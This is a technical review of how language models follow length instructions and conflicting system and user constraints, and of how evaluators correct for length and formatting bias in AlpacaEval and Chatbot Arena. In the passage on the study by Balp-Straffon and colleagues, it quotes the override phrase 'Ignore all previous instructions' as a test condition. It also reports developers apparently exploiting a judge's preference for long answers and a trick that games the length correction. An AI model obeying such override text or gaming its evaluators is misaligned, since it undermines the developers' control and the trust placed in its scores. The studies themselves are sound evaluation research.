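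Reasoning lets a model draft, count the words and revise, which it can't do in the answer itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in its reasoning in LIFEBench. LIFEBench reports in its summary that reasoning models lead on length instructions, and the three highest exact scores belong to them. The result is less clear when related models are compared with and without reasoning.

| Models | Exact score without reasoning | Exact score with reasoning |
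|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro / Thinking Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.3 | 47.7 |

The average gain is 0.4 points. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ in more than the use of reasoning, which makes them the weakest comparison. The Claude and Qwen3 pairs, which switch reasoning on and off in the same model, all show a gain, though it is negligible for Qwen3 32B.

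Reasoning made no difference to Claude's score at 16 words and helped most at 4,096 words, where the score rose from 34.4 to 46.7. Drafting and counting thousands of words in the reasoning would take many tokens, so the benefit at that length may come from planning sections. A tester could check this by comparing the reasoning text for short and long targets, and should also record the number of reasoning tokens, because a model may use several hundred to produce an answer of exactly 50 words.

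## Reading the result when two instructions contradict each other

When two instructions contradict each other, the response shows which one the model followed, but not why. The model may have followed it because it matches the model's default, is easier to carry out, has a certain place in the prompt, or comes from the developer rather than the user. A tester can tell these causes apart only by varying them separately.

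### Six conflicts in Control Illusion

Geng and colleagues released *Control Illusion* in 2025 and published a revised version in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. They combined each of 100 open-ended tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan or a resignation email, with six pairs of contradictory constraints.

| Conflict | One constraint | The other constraint |
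|---|---|---|
| Language | only English | only French |
| Case | all capital letters | all lowercase letters |
| Words | at least 300 | fewer than 50 |
| Sentences | at least 10 | fewer than 5 |
| Keywords | include "awesome" and "need" | do not include them |
| Frequency of "like" | at least 5 times | fewer than 2 times |

Each prompt put one constraint in the system message, which gave it priority, and the other in the user message, next to the task. Each pair appeared both ways round, which gives 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. The team also made a wordier version of every prompt to check that the results didn't depend on unnaturally short instructions. This increased the average task length from 15 words to 120.

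Besides this basic layout, the team tried repeating the task in the system message and tried adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to that message. They removed any remarks about the contradiction from the answers, and a program then sorted the answers into those that obeyed only the system's constraint, only the user's, or neither.

The table shows results for the short prompts, in percent. The last column averages all three layouts and both prompt lengths.

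| Model | One constraint, no conflict | System's constraint wins | Task repeated | Emphasis added | Average in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 31.3 | 63.8 | 40.8 |
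| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 45.8 |

All six models usually followed a constraint given on its own, with success rates between 74.8% and 90.8% across the short and long prompts. When two constraints conflicted, they followed the system's constraint only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average.

These averages should be compared with chance as well as with 100%. A model that picked one of the two constraints at random would obey the system's constraint a little under half the time, because some answers satisfy neither. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were close to that. The other four models were well below it, so they usually followed the user's constraint rather than choosing at random. The design can't show whether they did so because the constraint came from the user, because it came last, or because it was next to the task.

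Models follow a ranking of instructions much better when the prompt spells it out. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, Geng and colleagues added guidance about priority to the user message and marked the constraints explicitly. Obedience to the constraint with priority rose to between 52.4% and 80.7%, with Llama 3.1 70B rising from 14.2% to 79.7%. Much of the failure therefore comes from models not applying the ranking unprompted, even though they are able to.

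The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Qwen did so in 0.1% of answers, and Llama 3.1 70B, which did so most often, in 20.3%. Mentioning it didn't guarantee the intended result. When Llama 3.1 8B pointed out the conflict, it still obeyed only the user's constraint half the time. When GPT-4o pointed it out, it almost never obeyed only the user's constraint, but 51.4% of those answers satisfied neither constraint.

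### Priority adherence and constraint bias

Two scores in *Control Illusion* look only at answers that obey exactly one constraint. The priority adherence ratio measures how often the right one wins:

priority adherence = R1 / (R1 + R2)

R1 is the share of answers that obey only the constraint with priority, and R2 is the share that obey only the other one. For GPT-4o mini in the basic layout, R1 was 42.7% and priority adherence was 47.5%, so the model obeyed only the user's constraint in roughly 47% of answers and neither constraint in about 10%.

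Constraint bias measures which constraint a model tends to obey when neither has priority. To find it, Geng and colleagues put the task and both constraints in the user message and averaged the results over both orders:

constraint bias = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2)

Here R_c1 is the share of answers that obey only the first constraint, and R_c2 is the share that obey only the second. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two shares are equal.

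Suppose a model gives 200 answers to prompts containing instructions to write in all lowercase and in all capitals. It writes 120 answers in lowercase, 20 in capitals and 60 that follow neither instruction. The bias towards lowercase is calculated without those 60, as (120 − 20) / (120 + 20) = 100 / 140, or about 0.71.

A model that answered 6 times in lowercase, once in capitals and failed 193 times would get the same bias of 0.71, although it hardly ever obeyed either instruction. Seven answers are also too few to rule out an even split. A tester should therefore always report the number of failures along with the bias.

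Leaving out failures can change a conclusion about real models too. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examines conflicting instructions in agent tasks. In that study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b followed the developer's instruction in 75.7% of the replies that followed any of the competing instructions, but in 51.0% of all usable replies, including those in which the model took no action. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 62.9% to 34.6%.

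A constraint bias of 0.5 means that one constraint won 75% of the decided answers, and a bias of 0.8 means it won 90%. Geng and colleagues report that biases often exceeded 0.5 in either direction.

Priority adherence and constraint bias are most useful together. When the tester swaps the constraints, a model that always writes lowercase, whichever message asks for it, has a priority adherence of exactly 50%, and so does a model that chooses between the constraints at random. The constraint bias distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

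### What "all models favour lowercase" means

All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, at least ten sentences over fewer than five, and leaving keywords out over including them. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes such results as models defaulting to "inherent preferences such as favoring longer outputs or lowercase formatting". Models don't write in lowercase by default, though a reader could take this description to mean that they do.

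Models used lowercase more often than capitals when the prompt demanded both. An answer with ordinary capitalisation obeys neither constraint and is left out of the score, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would write that way unasked. Geng and colleagues suggest that models favour lowercase because it is more common in training text. Lowercase is also closer to what a model normally writes, since making an ordinary paragraph lowercase changes a few letters, while putting it in capitals changes nearly all of them.

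Measuring how strongly a model keeps to ordinary capitalisation would require testing that style against each unusual one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes both conflicts in a larger collection.

The bias towards ten or more sentences may only reflect a default length, since blog posts and stories often run to ten sentences without an instruction. The keyword result is ambiguous for the same reason, because many answers wouldn't contain "awesome" or "need" even without the ban.

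The models differed on the number of words. Qwen strongly favoured fewer than 50, and Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured at least 300. Qwen leaned towards longer answers when the constraint counted sentences and shorter ones when it counted words, so any one of these scores isn't good evidence of a general preference for long or short answers. The two conflicts don't test the same thing, because an answer of 200 words would probably contain ten sentences but satisfy neither word limit.

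### Preference, ease or order

Two measurements would help show what causes a constraint bias. One is how often each feature appears with no instruction, which catches cases like the missing keywords. The other is how often the model follows each constraint when it is the only one given.

A model with no preference can still show a bias if one instruction is easier to follow than the other. Suppose a model tries to write 100 answers in lowercase and 100 in capitals, and succeeds in 98 and 70 of them respectively. The bias calculation excludes failed attempts, so the result is (98 − 70) / (98 + 70), or 0.17. For ease alone to produce the 0.71 of the earlier example, the model would have to succeed at capitals only one-sixth as often as at lowercase.

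Geng and colleagues chose constraints that models usually obey, which makes such a large difference unlikely. But they published only an average over all the constraints, which could hide a low success rate for one of them. They did find that priority worked better for constraints on language and letter case than for constraints that require counting.

The remaining measurement is the effect of instruction order. Geng and colleagues averaged results across the two orders, which keeps an order effect from looking like a preference for one constraint but also hides the effect. The percentages in this invented example count only the answers that obeyed exactly one instruction, and show how many of those obeyed the lowercase instruction.

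| Model | Lowercase listed first | Lowercase listed second | Constraint bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 85% | 0.70 |
| B | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score, but the order of the instructions affects only B. Model C always follows whichever instruction comes first, but its score of 0 makes it look as if it has no tendency.

Order effects of this kind are common in recent open models. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 of them, most of them both with and without reasoning, on 1,080 short scenarios. In one type of scenario, the instructions call for different letter-case styles for the field names in a piece of data. When two contradictory lines were in the same message, between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first.

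Moving the two lines into separate messages lowered the share of responses that followed the first line by 20 to 61 points. In 16 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model then followed the later line more often than the first. Comparing a conflict inside one message with a conflict between messages therefore changes the effect of order as well as the sender.

If the model still uses lowercase whichever instruction comes first, never uses it unasked, and can produce it no more easily than capitals, then it does give the lowercase instruction more weight. Rewording both instructions would still be a useful check, because the result could depend on a particular phrase. In the language conflict, for instance, the task and both constraints are in English, which may favour an English answer.

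### Bosses, journals and majorities

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a social cue could decide a conflict. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to one of three pairs of sources: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or over 90% of professionals in a survey and a single participant. Each pair of constraints appeared in both orders and with the attributions swapped. The table gives priority adherence in percent, where the CEO, the journal or the majority has priority.

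| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social framings influence models more than system and user roles do, probably because models learn about authority from their original training text. All nine figures for social framings are higher than the corresponding figures for the system message.

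But the natural comparison is 50%, which a model would score if it ignored the attributions, because swapping them would turn each success into a failure. By that standard, attributing an instruction to the CEO hardly affected whether Qwen followed it. Claude's 32.4% is stranger because, if the design was fully balanced, Claude obeyed the intern about twice as often as the CEO.

The GPT-4o mini results are good evidence for all three framings, and the majority's constraint prevailed in all three models. But the majority's effect depended on order in at least one model. Claude obeyed the majority's constraint 75.6% of the time in one order and 30.8% in the other, although the paper's appendix describes the influence of order as modest or inconsistent.

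The system column is not a fair comparison either, because the system's constraint always came first, while the social framings appeared in both orders. Qwen's 14.4% is further from 50% than any of the social results, so something about the layout had a very large effect on Qwen, but in the wrong direction.

The exact wording of a social cue probably also matters. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models (2026)*, telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience made a difference of only 6%, which could easily be due to chance (p = .23). Explicit statements of authority had a larger effect. "CEO requires" is closer to an explicit order than to a credential, so its effect may not show how models respond to status in general.

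### The same conflict without a system message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues added the control that *Control Illusion* lacks. Their August 2026 study covers 41 conflicts, including JSON against plain text, bulleted against numbered lists, emoji against none, and first against third person. They tested eight models under four conditions:

- one constraint in the system message
- one constraint in the user message
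- opposite constraints in the two messages
- both constraints in the user message

For conflicts between messages, they also tried five phrasings of each side, such as putting "Ignore all previous instructions" before the user's constraint. With 50 tasks, this came to 114,800 prompts per model. Programs checked the answers, and the team revised 19 of the 41 checks after reading samples.

With a single constraint, every model averaged at least 94% compliance. When the two messages conflicted, the share of answers that obeyed only the system message's constraint ranged from 10% to 96% across the models. Good performance on single instructions therefore did not determine how a model handled a conflict.

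The fourth condition shows how much of this comes from the system message. Its result is the share of answers in which the first constraint wins when both are in the user message. Subtracting it gives what the team calls the System Authority Delta:

delta = share won by the system's constraint − share won by the first constraint in one user message

| Model | Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
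| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

In the first three models, an instruction did better in the system message. Gemma 3's result was near zero because its software has no separate system role and puts the developer's text into the user's message. In Qwen2.5 and the two Llama models, the instruction did worse in the system message than when placed first in the user's message.

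Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last group "anti-hierarchy", but their comparison also changes whether the two constraints share a message. Laddha and colleagues found that separating the constraints is enough to weaken the first line. Some of the negative values could therefore come from the message boundary rather than from the model ranking the developer lower. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama models or Qwen2.5, so nobody has checked this directly.

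Their own design avoids the problem by sending the same text either as a real system message or as a separate user message with a label naming the operator. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, using the real system message weakened the instruction in every model. In formatting tasks, it weakened the instruction in no model and strengthened it by 11 to 14 points in the two gpt-oss models. A result about system messages in coding agents may therefore not apply to formatting, or vice versa.

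The newest models in these two studies still differ widely. Across all task types in Laddha and colleagues' tests, models in the Qwen 3.5 family followed an earlier system instruction over the one that contradicted it in 12% to 42% of decided replies. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developers above users, did so in 63% and 76%. When the prompt gave each line a numbered priority, Qwen3.5-122B followed the ranking in 95% of decided replies with reasoning and 76% without it.

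All of these are open models. Laddha and colleagues left out hosted models, partly because their providers may add hidden system prompts. They list a broader test, IH-Benchmark, which covers 37 models, but note that it doesn't present the same lines in both orders. A developer using a current commercial assistant would have to run the controls on the product itself.

### Predicting the winner before the model answers

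The specific instructions in a conflict explain a lot of the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would follow the system message or the user. Its only inputs were which conflict the prompt contained, how each side was phrased and which constraint was in the system message. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

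They then tried to predict which instruction the model would follow from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The best linear probe reached 97%. They treat the 17 points above the baseline as information beyond what is visible in the prompt. That baseline is a much better comparison than chance.

The 80% baseline is probably too low, though. The simple classifier adds one effect for the conflict to another for the direction. It can learn that the model usually follows the system instruction in the tense conflict, but it can't learn that the model favors the present tense regardless of which instruction requires it. Constraint bias is a pattern of this kind, because it depends on the conflict and the direction together. A classifier that included this interaction might come closer to 97%.

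The probes also don't seem to have found a general signal for rank. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on one category of conflict were right only 50% of the time on average when tested on other categories, compared with 68% when tested on the same category. They may detect which kind of text the model is about to write rather than whose instruction it will follow.

### Changing the winner from inside the model

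Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether this information affects the answer by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its hidden states, as Merzouk and colleagues did for length. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each conflict, averaged the directions from the four probes, and added the average at the model's twelfth layer.

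The system's share of the wins rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only answers that a quality check accepted as genuine. The check matters because steering can ruin the text. With one of the other directions, the share appeared to be 27.6%, but 98.3% of the answers were stuck in a loop. The direction that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts raised the genuine share only to 15.6%, so a direction that predicts the result well isn't necessarily effective at changing it.

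The effect of steering depended on which instruction came from the system. When the system instruction was to use plain English and the user's was to use JSON, the steered model followed the system instruction 85% of the time. When the two were swapped, it almost never did. Tense showed the same pattern, with the model following the system instruction 95% of the time when it was to use the present tense and almost never when it was to use the past. In these two conflicts, steering could have pushed the model towards plain English and the present tense regardless of who asked for them.

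The other two conflicts are better evidence. In those, the model followed the system prompt more than 65% of the time in both directions, which a preference for one style can't explain. Some of the success with tense may also be a scoring error, because the program counted past-tense verbs and accepted an answer in the future tense as present.

Zeng had found a similar problem in 2025 with the same Llama model and an enlarged set of the *Control Illusion* conflicts. Zeng tried to use the model's response to majorities to strengthen its obedience to the system message. Zeng averaged the hidden states separately for prompts with a majority and prompts with a system message, then added the difference between the two averages to the hidden states for new prompts.

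The effect did not depend on who had given the instruction. In one test, the system message required "like" at least ten times in an explanation of linear regression, while the user wanted it fewer than twice. At a steering strength of 8, the model used it 20 times, as the system message required. When Zeng swapped the two requests, the model used "like" 339 times, now following the user. In a conflict over word count, steering shortened the answers in both arrangements.

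According to a summary of *Who is In Charge?*, steering strengthened whichever instruction the model "potentially internally preferred", and steering in random directions also increased compliance. The second result suggests that part of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, whatever the direction. Heavy steering makes a model repeat itself, and an answer that repeats "I's like a genius" hundreds of times will meet a minimum number of "like"s even though the model wasn't following any instruction.

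The claim about preference also goes beyond what these examples show. In one, the model was asked for the capital of China, with a system message limiting the answer to under five words and a user message requiring at least 30. With light steering, it wrote a long sentence, as the user wanted. Stronger steering made the answer shorter, which weakened the effect of the instruction the model had been following. A proper test would first measure the model's constraint bias with neither instruction in the system message, then steer the model and check whether it follows the constraint it already favoured more often.

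## Keeping length and formatting out of comparisons between answers

A program can check a word limit or a ban on lists, but a person or a model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) usually has to decide which of two answers is better. Each comparison produces a single verdict on the whole answer, so a model can win by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers as well as by writing better ones, and the win rate doesn't show why it won.

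Answer length can have a large effect on scores in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers, where an even result is 50%. It scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

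Some of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. But in a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, described by Borisov and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones, even though the question text already contained the answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

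### Subtracting the effect of length

The statistical remedy extends the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts a winner from the difference between two scores. That difference equals the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. Because effects are additive on this scale, an analyst can give length its own term and then remove it.

In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons and usually writes longer answers. The log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.405. Suppose A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of this. The remaining 0.105 converts back to a win rate:

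1 / (1 + e^−0.105) = 52.6%

If both models' answers were equally long, A would win about 53% of the time, so most of its lead came from length. The same correction for length matters less when one model is far ahead, and would lower a 90% win rate only to 87%.

The estimate of 0.30 has to come from comparisons in which the length difference varies. A regression fits the terms of the formula to the votes. If A wins more often when its answer is much longer than B's, the regression attributes that part of A's success to length. If A always wrote exactly twice as much as B, and there were no other models to compare, the regression could not separate A's quality from its length.

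### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues added this correction to AlpacaEval in 2024. Their formula has three terms:

log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The formula divides it by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, giving 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so making a very long answer even longer has almost no effect. The regression estimates a separate φ for each model, which measures how strongly length affects that model's chances. The instruction term accounts for tasks on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

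The length-controlled win rate is calculated by setting the length difference to zero for every instruction, converting the remaining log-odds to probabilities and averaging them. The table shows win rates in percent before and after this correction for models told to be concise, given no instruction about length, or told to be detailed.

| Model | Told to be concise | No such instruction | Told to be detailed |
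|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction removes most, but not all, of the advantage of asking for detail. Before the correction, Claude 2.1 asked for detailed answers beat GPT-4 at its standard settings by almost nine points. After it, the two were level, although GPT-4 led by five points when both models used their standard settings. Most models also still score lower when their answers are concise, either because the correction is incomplete or because shortening the answers removed something useful.

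Rankings changed considerably. GPT-4 (June 2023), whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus rose five places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

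To check that the new ranking was better, they compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Arena ranking had no correction for style at that time. The closer match suggests GPT-4 favoured length more than voters did, but it can't show whether voters favoured length too.

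A length correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because nearly all the bad answers were short and the regression attributed their losses to length. The published version limits how large the length coefficient φ can become, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

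An alternative called the length-balanced win rate was much easier to exploit. It calculates one win rate for the answers longer than the baseline's and another for the shorter ones, then averages the two. The same trick raised this score by 40.8 points, probably because a few excellent answers made up most of the longer group, whose win rate counts for half the score.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

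LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, controlled for four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature it took the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens thus differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS added them to the formula:

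log-odds of A beating B = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each coefficient γ measures how much its feature affects the vote. The same coefficients apply to all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with only the formatting features, and with only length.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
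|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If the common scale is the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56.2% of votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 50.8%. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant factor and formatting is secondary.

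The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the apparent effect of lists is an effect of length, or the reverse. When features are correlated like this, the total correction is more reliable than the share assigned to each feature.

The table shows how the corrections changed some models' ranks. Hard prompts are a separate category of more demanding requests.

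| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

With both length and formatting controlled for, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell well below the much larger models with which they had shared sixth place. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts. Many models shared a rank, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

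Controlling for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. A coefficient describes the effect of a typical difference between two answers, but a model's rank also depends on how unusual its length and formatting are. In their classifier study, Sun and colleagues found that a related model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often wrote without bold type or headings, which is consistent with this result.

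### How the Arena applies style control now

Style control appears to be the standard method on the Arena's main leaderboards. LMArena, the company that took over the project and is now called Arena, has logged every change of method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but the log contains no announcement that style control became standard. The company has also released the code behind its leaderboards, which includes an extended Bradley-Terry model for the style-controlled ones.

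In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This is the clearest evidence in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* that other leaderboards used style control by default, since the decision makes sense only if they did. The log doesn't record their switch to style control, so it probably happened before July 2025. No entry up to late October 2026 reverses either default.

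Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May it added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The comparisons drawn from ordinary chats also include more coding and instruction-following requests, so coefficients from 2024 may not describe current votes. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents ranks models partly on behaviour, such as whether users download the files a model produces, so votes on style play a smaller role there.

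*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. The effects of such features are hard to interpret. Arena warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case removing the effect of tone would also remove some of the effect of quality.

### Changing one feature of an answer

Testers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of the same answer, called a counterfactual pair. If a tester turns a paragraph into a list and changes nothing else, any change in the score must come from the list.

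A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change more than the tester asked for. It may correct a mistake, smooth the wording or replace the writer's style with its own. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a 2025 method by Reber and colleagues that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, deals with this by having the model rewrite twice, first adding the feature to the original answer and then removing it from the result. The tester compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out.

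Suppose a reward model gives an original answer 5.0 points, a longer rewrite 5.8, and a shortened rewrite of that longer version 5.5. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length adds 0.8 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3, and the other 0.5 comes from side effects of rewriting. The method works if those side effects are about the same in both rewrites. It can't correct for changes the model makes only when lengthening the text.

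Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make their 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, the flattery questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about language research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers, so those labels are less independent.

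The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which a rater chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. The table gives the average skew of four reward models and the skew of people.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

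The reward models chose the longer version in more than half of pairs, while people chose it in only a third. The human figure, based on about 90 usable pairs, has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, much less than the gap. The reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but that was more than twice as often as people did.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement rates depend partly on how one-sided the choices are. If people and reward models each independently chose the list 89.5% of the time, they would disagree in 19% of pairs, only slightly above the measured figure of about 15%. The reward models match people's general taste for lists, but the result is little evidence of whether they recognise the exceptions. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would give 48.5%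 disagreement, and the measured figure was above 50%. These reward models therefore seem unable to tell when people find technical language appropriate.

The human labels for length are also uncertain. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, and the average for length was 71.9%. If every vote was one or the other, only about 16% were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected from three people choosing at random. A reward model can't reliably match a majority vote that is partly due to chance, so the difference in skew is better evidence of a length bias than the number of individual disagreements.

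Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Testing one kind of automatic rater therefore doesn't show what biases another kind has.

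All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, which may explain some of their shared tendencies. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Retraining on edited pairs lowered the average disagreement to 32.5%.

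Two details show how hard it is to change only one feature of an answer. In the paper's example of a length pair, the short version says that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, a daily duration and cortisol, and changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification". People may have rejected such long versions for their stilted wording rather than their length. Also, the printed prompt for removing list structure tells the model to remove flattery instead. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but anyone repeating the test should check the released code.

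### Comparing style with correctness

A tester can find out how serious a bias is by varying correctness as well as style. This requires four versions of each answer: correct and plain, correct and formatted, wrong and plain, wrong and formatted. An invented judge might produce these results:

| Pair | Judge chooses the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Both answers in the same style | 90% |
| Only the correct answer formatted | 97% |
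| Only the wrong answer formatted | 70% |

In log-odds, correctness alone adds 2.2. Formatting the correct answer adds about 1.3, and formatting the wrong one subtracts about the same amount, so formatting counts for roughly 60% as much as correctness with this judge. The last row shows that formatting raises the judge's error rate from 10% to 30%. Reporting only a 79% preference for formatting, which is equivalent to 1.3 in log-odds, wouldn't show whether the judge overlooks errors.

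### The objection that length carries content

The main objection to length control is that longer answers may win because they contain more. LMSYS concedes that its analysis can't rule this out, and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression captures only the fact that longer answers win more often, so it attributes the explanation's value to length and removes it.

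In the earlier example, length accounted for 0.30 of A's log-odds. Suppose that 0.20 of this came from useful information in the longer answers and 0.10 from bias. The fair log-odds would then be 0.305, a win rate of 57.6% instead of 52.6%. The votes and lengths would be the same if all 0.30 came from bias, so more data of the same kind could not show which explanation is right. The experiment with truncated answers is an extreme version of this problem, because the correction adjusted for the answers' shortness when they were actually bad.

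Human ratings give the objection some support. In the preference data that Singhal and colleagues studied, raters chose the longer of two ordinary answers 56% to 63% of the time. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues edited, the added text was mostly filler, and people chose the longer version only 34% of the time. The questions and raters differed, but the results are consistent with people valuing the content of long answers and disliking padding.

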